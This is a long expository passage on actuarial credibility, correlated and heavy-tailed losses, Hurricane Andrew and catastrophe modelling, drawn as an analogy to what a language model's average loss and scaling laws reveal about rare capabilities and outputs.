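If claims follow a Poisson distribution with mean n, their standard deviation is √n. A normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. For claims to fall within 5% of their mean that often, 0.05n must equal 1.645√n, which gives n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082. A 10% margin would require only 271 claims. Longley-Cook calls both the 90% probability and the 5% margin arbitrary, and says the standard matters mainly because it leads actuaries to treat different bodies of data consistently.

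Dividing the required number of claims by the claim rate gives the required exposure. In Mahler and Dean's example of home insurance with 0.04 claims per house-year, 1,082 claims correspond to about 27,000 house-years. For fires at 1 per 1,000 house-years, the same standard takes more than a million house-years. Estimating the cost of claims takes more data. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice their mean, the requirement rises to 5,410 claims.

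A group with fewer than 1,082 expected claims gets partial credibility, equal to the square root of the ratio of its expected claims to 1,082. The town with 2,000 house-years would expect two fires at the pool's rate, so its record gets a weight of about 4%. Bühlmann's formula gave it 33%. The older rule depends only on how noisy the town's record is, whereas Bühlmann's also depends on how well the pool's average is likely to fit the town. If towns differ widely, even a noisy local record deserves considerable weight, because the pool's average is a poor estimate of any one town's rate.

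The weight also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. In Longley-Cook's example, fire marshals' reports from Oregon may be highly credible for comparing levels of fire protection within Oregon but less credible for making the same comparison in New York.

### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a manufacturer tests a device 1,000 times without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

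(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.003, or 3 failures per 1,000 uses. At that rate, the device would fail about 30,000 times if customers used it 10 million times.

The 95% confidence in this limit means that if the true rate were above 3 per 1,000, a run of 1,000 clean tests would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that depends on what one believed before testing. Much lower rates can still cause many failures, and the tests would usually miss them. A device that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time and then fail about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. Lowering the upper limit to 10 failures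 in 10 million uses would take 3 million clean tests.

Even these figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the testers would recognise a failure. If the 1,000 tests repeat ten situations a hundred times each, they may provide little more information about new situations than ten tests would. The same limits apply to tests of language models for rare outputs.

A single best estimate, as opposed to an upper limit, needs an assumption about the rate before testing. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a standard formula for this. If the prior belief about a failure rate follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after x failures in n tests the estimated rate is

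(a + x) / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, every failure rate from zero to one is equally plausible before testing. After 1,000 clean tests, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Suppose instead that similar devices fail about once in 100,000 uses and that the manufacturer gives this as much weight as 100,000 tests, so that a = 1 and b = 99,999. The same 1,000 clean tests then give an estimate of 1/101,000, or about 99 failures in 10 million uses. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the comparison with similar devices.

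### Pricing a risk without a claims record

Insurers often face this problem when they offer a new kind of cover. In a passage that Longley-Cook quotes, Bailey says that underwriters may disagree a good deal about the right rate, but their consensus "invariably produces a rate". They soon come to think of it as the correct one. When claims data arrive, they ask how much the data should change the rate, and credibility theory supplies an answer.

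Suppose an insurer starts to cover electric scooters and has no claims history for them. It might begin with the rate for mopeds, perhaps adjusted for speed and for where people ride, say 20 claims per 1,000 vehicle-years. If its underwriters give this starting rate as much weight as 500 scooter-years of real experience, k is 500. After 1,000 scooter-years and 50 claims, Z is two thirds, and the new estimate is 40 claims per 1,000. The starting rate was much too low, but the first 1,000 scooter-years of data corrected much of the error.

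Insurers can also write contracts whose price adjusts as losses occur. Bühlmann lists methods insurers use when data on a class are missing or doubtful, including discounts for customers who make no claims, shares in the insurer's profits, and reinsurance premiums that rise or fall with losses. These methods reduce the harm done by a bad first price, as long as the losses come while the contract is still running.

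Bailey's remarks explain how insurers correct their first rates but give no measure of how accurate those rates were. Correction is quick for scooters because claims are frequent, small and prompt. It can be very slow in other lines, such as long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. American insurers began selling these policies in large numbers in the 1980s. They had little history with them, so they based part of their pricing on other kinds of insurance and assumed that many customers would drop their policies before making a claim. Far fewer customers dropped them than the insurers expected. Most claims came decades after the sale, and by then the companies had sold millions of underpriced policies. Many had to ask regulators for steep price increases, and Penn Treaty, a specialist insurer, went into liquidation in 2017.

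## Where pooling fails because of shared causes or heavy tails

The long-term care insurers had sold millions of policies, but pooling did not protect them, because they had made the same wrong assumption about every policy. Fires can have a shared cause too. In a dry, windy year every house near a forest is more likely to burn, so a forecast of 100 fires, give or take 10, can be badly wrong.

### Correlated claims

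The variance np(1 − p) holds only for independent claims. If claims are correlated, every ordered pair of policies adds a covariance to it. When the correlation between any two policies is r, that covariance is rp(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The variance of the number of claims is therefore

np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With 100,000 policies, p = 0.001 and r = 0.001, the bracket is about 101. The standard deviation rises from about 10 claims to about 100, which is also the expected number of claims.

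Even a correlation of 0.001 matters when events are rare. The chance that two given houses both burn is p² + rp(1 − p), or about two in a million, compared with one in a million if fires were independent. Learning that one house had burned would therefore double the chance for any other. The pool contains about five billion pairs of houses, so their small covariances add substantially to the variance of the total loss.

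As n grows, the relative spread approaches √(r(1 − p)/p), which here is almost exactly 100%.

| Policies | Expected claims | Relative spread if independent | Relative spread if r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 141% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |

Growing the pool beyond 100,000 policies hardly improves the forecast. However large the pool becomes, its relative spread stays at least as wide as that of 1,000 independent policies.

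### A rate that changes for everyone

A common shock is one cause that produces losses across many members of a pool. Suppose that one year in ten is dry. Each house has a 1 in 250 chance of burning in a dry year and a 1 in 1,500 chance in any other year. Within any one year, the fires are independent. The long-run average rate is still 1 per 1,000, and the correlation between fires at any two houses is 0.001.

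The company with 100,000 policies will have about 67 fires in an ordinary year and about 400 in a dry one. The long-run average is still correct, but the count comes close to it, between 80 and 120, in only about one year in twenty. If fires were independent, the count would fall in that range in nineteen years out of twenty.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and actuary, shows how the law of large numbers changes when risks share a cause. Risks are exchangeable if the probability of a pattern of claims depends only on the number of claims, not on which policies produce them. An insurer that can't tell its houses apart can treat them as exchangeable even when a shared cause links them. De Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no outcomes has the same probabilities as a two-step process that draws a rate at random from some distribution, then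 draws all the outcomes independently at that rate. The average still converges, but to the rate drawn in the first step. As the pool grows, the share of houses that burn in a year settles near either 0.67 or 4 per 1,000, and the insurer may not know beforehand which it will be.

The company can learn an unknown rate from claims if the rate stays the same from year to year, but if the weather sets a new rate each year, the company has to learn how often dry years occur, which takes many years of records however many houses it insures. Thirty years of records on ten million houses contain only about three dry years. A company with ten years of records has a 35% chance of having seen none. Its counts would then fit a Poisson distribution with a mean of 67 very well, and the company could not tell from them that 400 fires were possible. The same problem can arise with a language model, since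 a single fault may affect all its users.

Common shocks also affect when an insurer has to pay. The 2015 paper *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* points out that correlated claims strain an insurer's cash by forcing it to pay many customers at once. It argues that a market for catastrophe insurance can fail and stay failed.

### Heavy tails

Even independent claims can defeat pooling if their sizes vary enough. A distribution has a heavy tail, in the sense that matters here, when the few largest losses make up much of the total. The usual model is a power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the smallest possible loss is

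P(X > x) = 1/x^α

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be exceeded when α is 2, but only ten times less likely when α is 1. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less.

Pareto losses with α = 1 have an infinite mean. If we sort them into bands from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band before but ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount, about 2.3, to the expected loss. There are infinitely many bands, so the sum grows without limit. With α = 2, the bands add 1.8, 0.18, 0.018 and so on, and the mean is 2. Infinite means can come from ordinary quantities. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of dividing 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and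 1, which produces a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

The tail index determines how an average of independent losses behaves:

- If α is above 2, the square-root rule holds, and a hundred times as many claims reduce the usual error tenfold.
- If α is between 1 and 2, the average still converges, but more slowly, and its errors do not follow the normal curve. With α = 1.5, reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many claims.
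- If α is 1 or less, the average grows without limit. With α = 0.7, ten times as many claims typically give an average about 2.7 times as high, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous loss.

Chen and Wang collect tail index estimates for many kinds of loss, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber incidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Such estimates depend on a small part of the data. The common Hill method takes the largest few per cent of the losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest loss in that group, and inverts the result. A few more large losses could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

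Chen and Wang accept that no real loss can be infinite, since the world contains a finite amount of money, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. With α = 0.7, for example, capping losses at a million times the smallest loss gives a mean of about 208 times the smallest loss. Raising the cap to 100 million times the smallest loss increases the mean to about 835 times. The capped mean depends largely on where the forecaster put the cap, and the claims may contain no information about where it should be.

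### When sharing a loss makes it worse

Suppose two insurers each face an independent loss of at least $1 million, with α = 1. Each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they agree to split both losses equally, each will lose more than $10 million whenever the two losses total more than $20 million. There is a 9.75% chance that at least one loss exceeds $20 million, and smaller losses can also add up to more than that. Sharing therefore raises each insurer's chance of losing more than $10 million from 10% to about 11.5%. With α = 2, the same agreement would reduce the chance from 1% to about 0.6%.

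Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, any weighted average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. When insurers share losses, each pays a smaller part of each loss but pays more often, and with tails this heavy the second effect is stronger. The result is impossible when the mean is finite, because the average of several losses then has the same mean as a single loss, and its mean would have to be higher if it were more likely to exceed every such amount.

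*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the discovery that diversification can increase risk back to Eugene Fama's 1965 work on a different family of infinite-mean distributions. In 2009, Paul Embrechts and others showed that for independent losses with any power-law tail and α below 1, pooling eventually raises the capital needed to cover all but the very worst outcomes. When α is above 1, pooling lowers that capital. So whether pooling helps in this sense depends on whether the mean is finite. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, pooling still helps, but less.

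Insurance markets can fail even when sharing risk among enough insurers would work. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, modelled heavy-tailed losses and insurers with limited liability, whose owners can lose no more than they have invested. Sharing risk among a few insurers may leave each of them worse off, even when sharing it among many would help them all. No insurer then gains by being the first to share, and insurers may refuse to cover the risk even though the industry has enough capital to cover it. The paper suggests that a central agency could coordinate the insurers.

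### Estimating losses larger than any on record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, including values larger than any yet observed. Its first main theorem is a counterpart of the central limit theorem for maximums instead of totals. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, and shift and rescale it as n grows. If its distribution settles down to a definite shape, that shape must be one of three:

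- the Gumbel distribution, for tails that fall away roughly exponentially or faster, such as those of the normal curve;
- the Fréchet distribution, for power-law tails;
- the Weibull distribution, for some quantities that have an upper limit.

Keeping only the largest loss of each year wastes data, so analysts often use every loss above a high threshold u. A second theorem says that, for most of the distributions statisticians use, the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

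P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail follows a power law with α = 1/ξ when ξ is positive, is exponential when ξ is zero, and has an upper limit when ξ is negative.

The T-year return level is the loss that the insurer should expect to see exceeded once in T years on average. If losses exceed the threshold λ times a year, it is

u + (β/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

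Suppose an insurer's thirty years of records contain thirty storms that each cost more than $100 million, and β is also $100 million. The return levels then depend on ξ as follows.

| Return period | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $330 million | $530 million | $1 billion |
| 100 years | $560 million | $1.9 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,000 years | $790 million | $6.2 billion | $100 billion |

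Thirty storms are too few to show which column is right. The standard error of an estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. For an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.27 and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to about 1. The data are therefore compatible with a 100-year storm of $560 million and with one of $10 billion.

The interval also leaves out the chance that the formula is wrong. The theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises, but doesn't specify how high a threshold is high enough. Any extrapolation assumes that the tail beyond the data continues the tail within it. That may be false if the largest losses arise differently, for example when a storm hits a large city and all the earlier ones hit farmland or small towns. The assumption is just as important when researchers apply these methods to language model outputs.

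A short record can easily make a risk look smaller than it is. A 100-year loss is one with about a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so about 74% of thirty-year records will not contain one.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida just south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion, according to Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*. The previous record was $4.2 billion, for Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989. Lecomte and Gahagan quote the rating agency A. M. Best as saying that many weather experts had expected less than $10 billion of insured damage from even the worst American hurricane. PropertyCasualty360's *Through his eyes* (2012) reports that the industry had based its worst case for Florida on Hugo. Karen Clark, a pioneer of computer models of catastrophes, says there that insurers tended to look at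 "what just happened versus what could happen".

Insurers' prices also relied on the recent past. Many companies used a procedure from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body. *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads* (Bradshaw and Homan, 1992) described it a few months before the storm. For each year, the procedure divided wind losses by all other losses. It took the excess from years in which this ratio was unusually high, averaged it over the whole record, and added the result to the price. The record covered only about thirty years, because insurers had not sold the modern homeowners policy before then.

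Bradshaw and Homan called this reliance on past losses the method's "one major flaw". Most experts thought that Florida had just had fewer hurricanes than in any other thirty-year period, so the method made the state look safer than it was. It made South Carolina look more dangerous than it was, because it treated Hugo as a storm that would return every thirty years, when experts thought once a century more likely. The method also didn't account for people moving to the coast. Lecomte and Gahagan give the value of insured coastal property in Florida as $333 billion in 1980 and $872 billion in 1993.

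The two actuaries tried adding one hypothetical storm to the record. For Connecticut, where only one year out of 29 had counted as unusual, the old method added about 1.4% to the price for severe wind. They then used a computer model to estimate the cost of a storm expected once in fifty years, and included it as the fiftieth year of a fifty-year record. This raised the addition to 3.8%, most of which came from the hypothetical storm.

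In 1992 Florida's homeowners insurers paid $10.10 in claims for every dollar they collected in premiums. *Cursing Katrina* (Kellner 2005) reports that Hurricane Andrew wiped out all the profit the insurer Allstate had made in the state since the 1950s. Nine insurance companies failed as a direct result of the storm. The state's guarantee fund then charged the surviving companies for the unpaid claims, which made a tenth company insolvent. By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies, and the state temporarily stopped them.

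Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that such a loss could have been foreseen. She wrote that Andrew "was not a rare event" and had been about as intense as Hugo. The main difference was that nearly four times as many people lived around Miami as around Charleston. Meteorologists later raised Andrew from category 4 to category 5, so Clark understated the storm's strength, but her point about the number of people in its path still holds. She had already described a way to simulate such losses in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment in Management* (1986), which cited estimates that insured catastrophe losses could exceed $16 billion in a year.

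### How catastrophe models replaced averages of past losses

A catastrophe model draws on records of hurricanes, which go back more than a century, instead of relying only on records of claims. Walters and Morin (1997), in *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited*, set out how it works:

1. Analysts fit probability distributions to the features of past storms, such as air pressure at the centre, size, speed and point of landfall. They draw from these distributions to create more than 5,000 artificial storms, each with its own probability. They deliberately include more of the very rare storms than chance would supply and then adjust the probabilities to compensate.
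2. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed in every postal district along its path.
3. Curves supplied by engineers convert wind speed into damage for each type of building.
4. The model applies the terms of the insurance, such as the share of the damage that the owner must bear.

For a standard house in one district, the expected yearly loss is

F × Σ (probability of the storm × insured value × share of value destroyed)

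F is the number of hurricanes that reach the United States each year, about 1.3, and the sum covers all the artificial storms. Suppose one storm has a probability of 0.001 and would destroy a fifth of a house and contents insured for $180,000. That storm adds 1.3 × 0.001 × $36,000, or about $47, to the expected yearly loss.

The model can also apply each storm to all the company's houses at once. The resulting distribution of total losses includes the common shock, because a single storm damages thousands of houses in the same run. Updating the list of houses accounts for population growth, which the old averages missed.

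Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, the modelling company AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012) recall that most of the industry did not believe it. The estimate was about 16% too low, but far closer than the industry's worst-case estimates. This was an early test of AIR's damage calculation, but not of its storm frequencies, because AIR already knew where the hurricane had struck.

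Frequency is harder to check. Walters and Morin acknowledge that simulating thousands of storms removes random variation from the calculation but does not make its inputs correct, and that the past hundred years may not represent the next hundred. PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) warns that the models' estimates of maximum loss can give "a false sense of security", though the article also promotes a newer method. Even damage estimates differ. According to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), two modelling firms estimate that the same storm on the same track would now cost insurers about $100 billion, while Clark's firm estimates $70 billion. A track 50 miles further north, into Miami, would cost more than $200 billion.

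### What makes some catastrophes insurable

Insurers still sell hurricane cover, so shared causes and heavy tails do not rule insurance out. They have several ways to cope.

One remedy is to pool risks that have separate causes. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. If a company spread its fire policies equally over ten regions whose dry years were independent, the relative spread of its claims would fall from about 100% to about 32%. The square-root rule now applies to the number of regions instead of the number of houses. This limits the benefit, because the world has far fewer independent regions than houses.

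Insurers can also limit what they must pay on each claim. A maximum payment gives each claim a finite mean, however heavy the tail of the damage. In June 1997 the insurer USAA passed some of its hurricane risk to investors by issuing a catastrophe bond. Buyers would lose interest, and in some cases their capital, if a major hurricane cost the company more than $1 billion. Investors wanted more of these bonds than USAA had planned to sell. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) estimated that reinsurers worldwide provided about $50 billion of cover against natural disasters for $6 billion a year in premiums, and described new reinsurers in Bermuda that relied on catastrophe models.

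Physical models help insurers set prices and decide how many houses to insure in one area, but they do not guarantee a profit. Four hurricanes in 2004 cost Allstate $2 billion and, Kellner reports, erased everything it had earned from home insurance in Florida since Andrew. Insurers are also least protected against the worst events. *The market for catastrophe risk* found that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance against large catastrophes and that its price is high relative to expected losses. It attributes this mainly to restrictions on the supply of capital.

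In 1993, Florida created a public fund that charges insurers premiums and reimburses part of their hurricane losses. By the end of 1997 it could pay about $8 billion, though it would have had to borrow about $6 billion of that. Lecomte and Gahagan explain that the fund never has to pay more than its assets plus what it can borrow. Its largest possible payment can therefore be calculated without knowing how much damage the next hurricane will do, but someone else must bear any loss above that limit.

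## What a language model's average loss measures and what it leaves undetermined

An insurer knows it is counting policies, claims and dollars. To treat a language model as an insurance pool, we have to decide what takes the place of the policy, and there are at least four candidates.

| In place of the policy | In place of the claim | How the average loss treats it |
|---|---|---|
| A token of held-out text | A poor prediction of that token | The token's loss is one of the numbers in the average |
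| A user's query | A harmful answer | The average contains no queries and no judgement of harm |
| A task, such as three-digit addition | A wrong answer | The average covers the task only as far as the text contains examples of it |
| A whole model | A loss well above the forecast | The average is a single result |

The law of large numbers applies to tokens because researchers can test a model on hundreds of millions of them. The insurance argument depends on the law also applying to queries, because people are exposed to harm through queries. Scaling laws compare whole models, and researchers have far fewer models than tokens.

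### Measuring one model and forecasting the next

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested their models on 204,800 passages, or about 840 million tokens. For a model with 50 million parameters, the standard error of the average loss due to the choice of test text was only 0.00063 nats. The average is this precise because there are so many passages, even though the tokens within a passage are far from independent, since they share an author and a subject. The standard error implies that the average loss varied from passage to passage with a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats. If the roughly 4,100 tokens in a passage had been independent, that standard deviation would have been below 0.08 nats, even if the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 5 nats.

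Training the model again changes the loss more than changing the test text does. Ajroldi and colleagues trained the small model five times, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, nearly all of it due to those differences in training. A longer test would not reduce this variation, because a run's starting values affect its predictions of every token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger standard deviation, 0.0082 nats, for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. Both are small compared with a loss of 2 or 3 nats.

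The law of large numbers therefore explains why a measured loss is close to the model's true average on that kind of text, but not why this average should fall smoothly from one model to the next. If the loss had jumped up and down as models grew, averaging over the same 840 million tokens would have measured every jump just as precisely.

The smooth fall between models is a curve that researchers fit to far fewer observations. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to models with up to 983 million parameters and checked them on models with 1.7 billion. One was the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The other adds the two shrinking terms together and raises the sum to a power k:

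L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The best value of k was about 0.41, and any value below 1 means extra data helps a large model more than a small one. The typical error for the 1.7-billion-parameter models was 0.017 nats with the older formula and 0.0056 with the newer one. More test text would hardly have reduced either error, because both come mainly from the curve and the training runs.

The two formulas also give different estimates of the floor E, the loss that unlimited scale would reach. The estimates are 1.42 and 1.03 nats, though the first has a standard error of 0.25. Two curves can therefore fit the losses of the same models to within about 0.02 nats and still differ by 0.39 nats on the floor. Ajroldi and colleagues conclude that such curves can extrapolate over roughly one order of magnitude, but leave open what happens much further out.

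A scaling law describes the best result of a search over models, unlike an insurer's forecast, which describes the ordinary result of a pool. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training configurations (sets of choices such as the learning rate) they tried at each model size. They fitted curves to the best runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the curves on larger models. No scaling law appeared with four configurations per size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. The difference between the ordinary and the best result matters less for large models, which are easier to tune. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

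### Why the curve might be smooth

The best-known explanation is the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues set out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). It makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A model either has a given one or lacks it.
2. Some skills reduce the average loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
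3. The frequencies with which text calls for these skills follow a power law. The k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n skills still has the extra loss from all the others, which is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(αn^α)

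The loss above the floor is then a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α. If every skill instead requires a fixed number of examples, rare skills need a lot of text, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1). Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a public family of language models. With that exponent, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its loss above the floor.

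"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" first tests its idea on artificial data with 500 tasks. In each task, a small network received 100 random bits and had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks came up much more often than others. The loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different times for different tasks, and the average loss over all tasks fell along a smooth power law.

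This smoothness comes from adding many small steps that happen at different times. Unlike the smoothness of losses in a pool of independent fires, it does not require chance variations to cancel out.

The results on real text were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The pattern on most tokens fits the quantization model only if several skills help to predict the same token. Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the slope was −1.24, whereas the theory implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many alternatives. They also conceded that learning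 might be gradual even at the finest level, which would be a simpler explanation.

Later experiments give stronger evidence that averages hide steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits. When they then divided each example's loss among the directions in which the model's parameters had moved, they also found a separate skill, carrying a digit, that did not appear in the ordinary loss curves.

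In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to about 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned that token. The drop in loss had a similar shape whether it came early or late, so they replaced all the curves with one average shape and kept only the learning times. This was enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell as training steps, data or model size increased.

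An S-shaped curve can describe a gradual change as well as a sudden one, so the fits do not prove that skills are indivisible. The learning times also come from the same runs whose loss they reproduce, so they explain a known curve but do not forecast a new one. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a further experiment. They gave more weight to training samples with many tokens that an earlier run had learned in the next stretch of training, and the test loss then fell 11% faster.

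*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, although many build on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add prerequisites by setting a skill's priority to its frequency divided by the difficulty of learning it with the skills the network already has. On 64 artificial tasks of equal complexity, networks tended to learn the common ones first, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times wider than the drop on a typical task. In another experiment, some tasks were built out of simpler ones. The networks learned the simple tasks first with one mixture, but changing only how often each kind appeared made them learn most of the composite tasks first.

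Other researchers explain the curve without power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 points and randomly placed links. Neither the graph nor the walks contain any power law, yet the loss fell as a power law in both model size and data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) attributes the power law to the softmax, the operation that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. As these probabilities concentrate on a few options, training slows in a way that produces a power law regardless of the data.

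By contrast, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measured properties of text, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The prediction agreed with experiments on two text collections. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from the data, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

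Power-law frequencies can therefore produce a smooth curve, but so can other things. Settling the dispute would do little to help forecast capabilities, because none of these theories explains how to tell from the average loss which skill a model will learn next. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill from how often it would help predict the training text. But someone must first think of the skill and estimate that frequency, which requires information beyond the average loss.

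### One curve, many histories

The average loss is a weighted sum over kinds of text:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Each w is the share of tokens of one kind, and each L on the right is the average loss on that kind. As with brick and wooden houses, many combinations of these averages give the same overall average loss.

Suppose that one token in a million requires a certain skill, and that learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.5. The probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 0.7% to 61%, which for many purposes is the difference between lacking the skill and having it. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 4.5 millionths of a nat.

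| Source of change in the total loss | Size in nats | Multiple of the skill's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the skill | 0.0000045 | 1 |
| Choice of test text (Ajroldi and colleagues) | 0.00063 | 140 |
| Retraining the same small model (Ajroldi and colleagues) | 0.0027 | 600 |
| Retraining with little data (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 0.0082 | 1,800 |

A model could gain or lose about 600 skills of this size without moving the total by more than one standard deviation of the retraining noise. Researchers would have to average roughly 350,000 retrained models to reduce that noise to the size of one skill's effect.

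Researchers could easily detect the change by looking at the losses on individual tokens. A test text of 840 million tokens contains about 840 that call for the skill, and a drop of 4.5 nats in their average loss would be unmistakable. Averaging those losses with all the others hides the drop.

Suppose a model learns ten such skills during training, one at a time and at regular intervals. It could learn them in 3,628,800 different orders, and every order would give the same loss curve. One of these skills, such as writing malicious software, might come first in one order and last in another.

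In practice, models tend to learn common skills early, and in the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in independent training runs. So even when the average loss doesn't determine whether a model has a capability, we may be able to predict it from other evidence, such as the contents of the training text or tests of smaller models.

Two models with the same average loss can also have quite different distributions of loss across individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes this and suggests that the full distribution would help to predict scores on downstream tasks.

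Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar distinction between two claims about scale. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in computing power. Experiments can refute it, for example if the loss stops falling. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute this hypothesis in its present form, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. Their criticism would not apply to a forecast that named an ability, a test and a model size in advance, but the loss curve alone does not provide such a forecast. If the formula for loss includes a floor, the predicted curve eventually flattens, so a flattening loss counts against the weak hypothesis only if the forecaster has committed to a value for the floor.

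### What a low loss rules out

As with the wooden houses, the overall average limits how high one group's average can be, but for rare kinds of text the limit is too high to be useful. If a kind of text makes up one token in a million, an overall average loss of 2 nats per token means only that the average loss on that text is at most 2 million nats per token.

A more useful limit concerns what the model writes. Let P be the distribution of real text and Q the model's distribution. The loss has two parts:

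L = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, and the floor E in the scaling formula should match it. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over real text. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the real one and positive otherwise.

Take any event, such as "the next word is an insult", and suppose that it has probability p in real text and q in the model's output. Sorting all possible outcomes into two classes, those in which the event happens and those in which it does not, can reduce the gap but never increase it. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to prove limits of this kind. It follows that

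p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

If the event is almost absent from real text, p is close to zero. The first term then disappears and the second becomes −ln(1 − q), so

−ln(1 − q) ≤ D, or q ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

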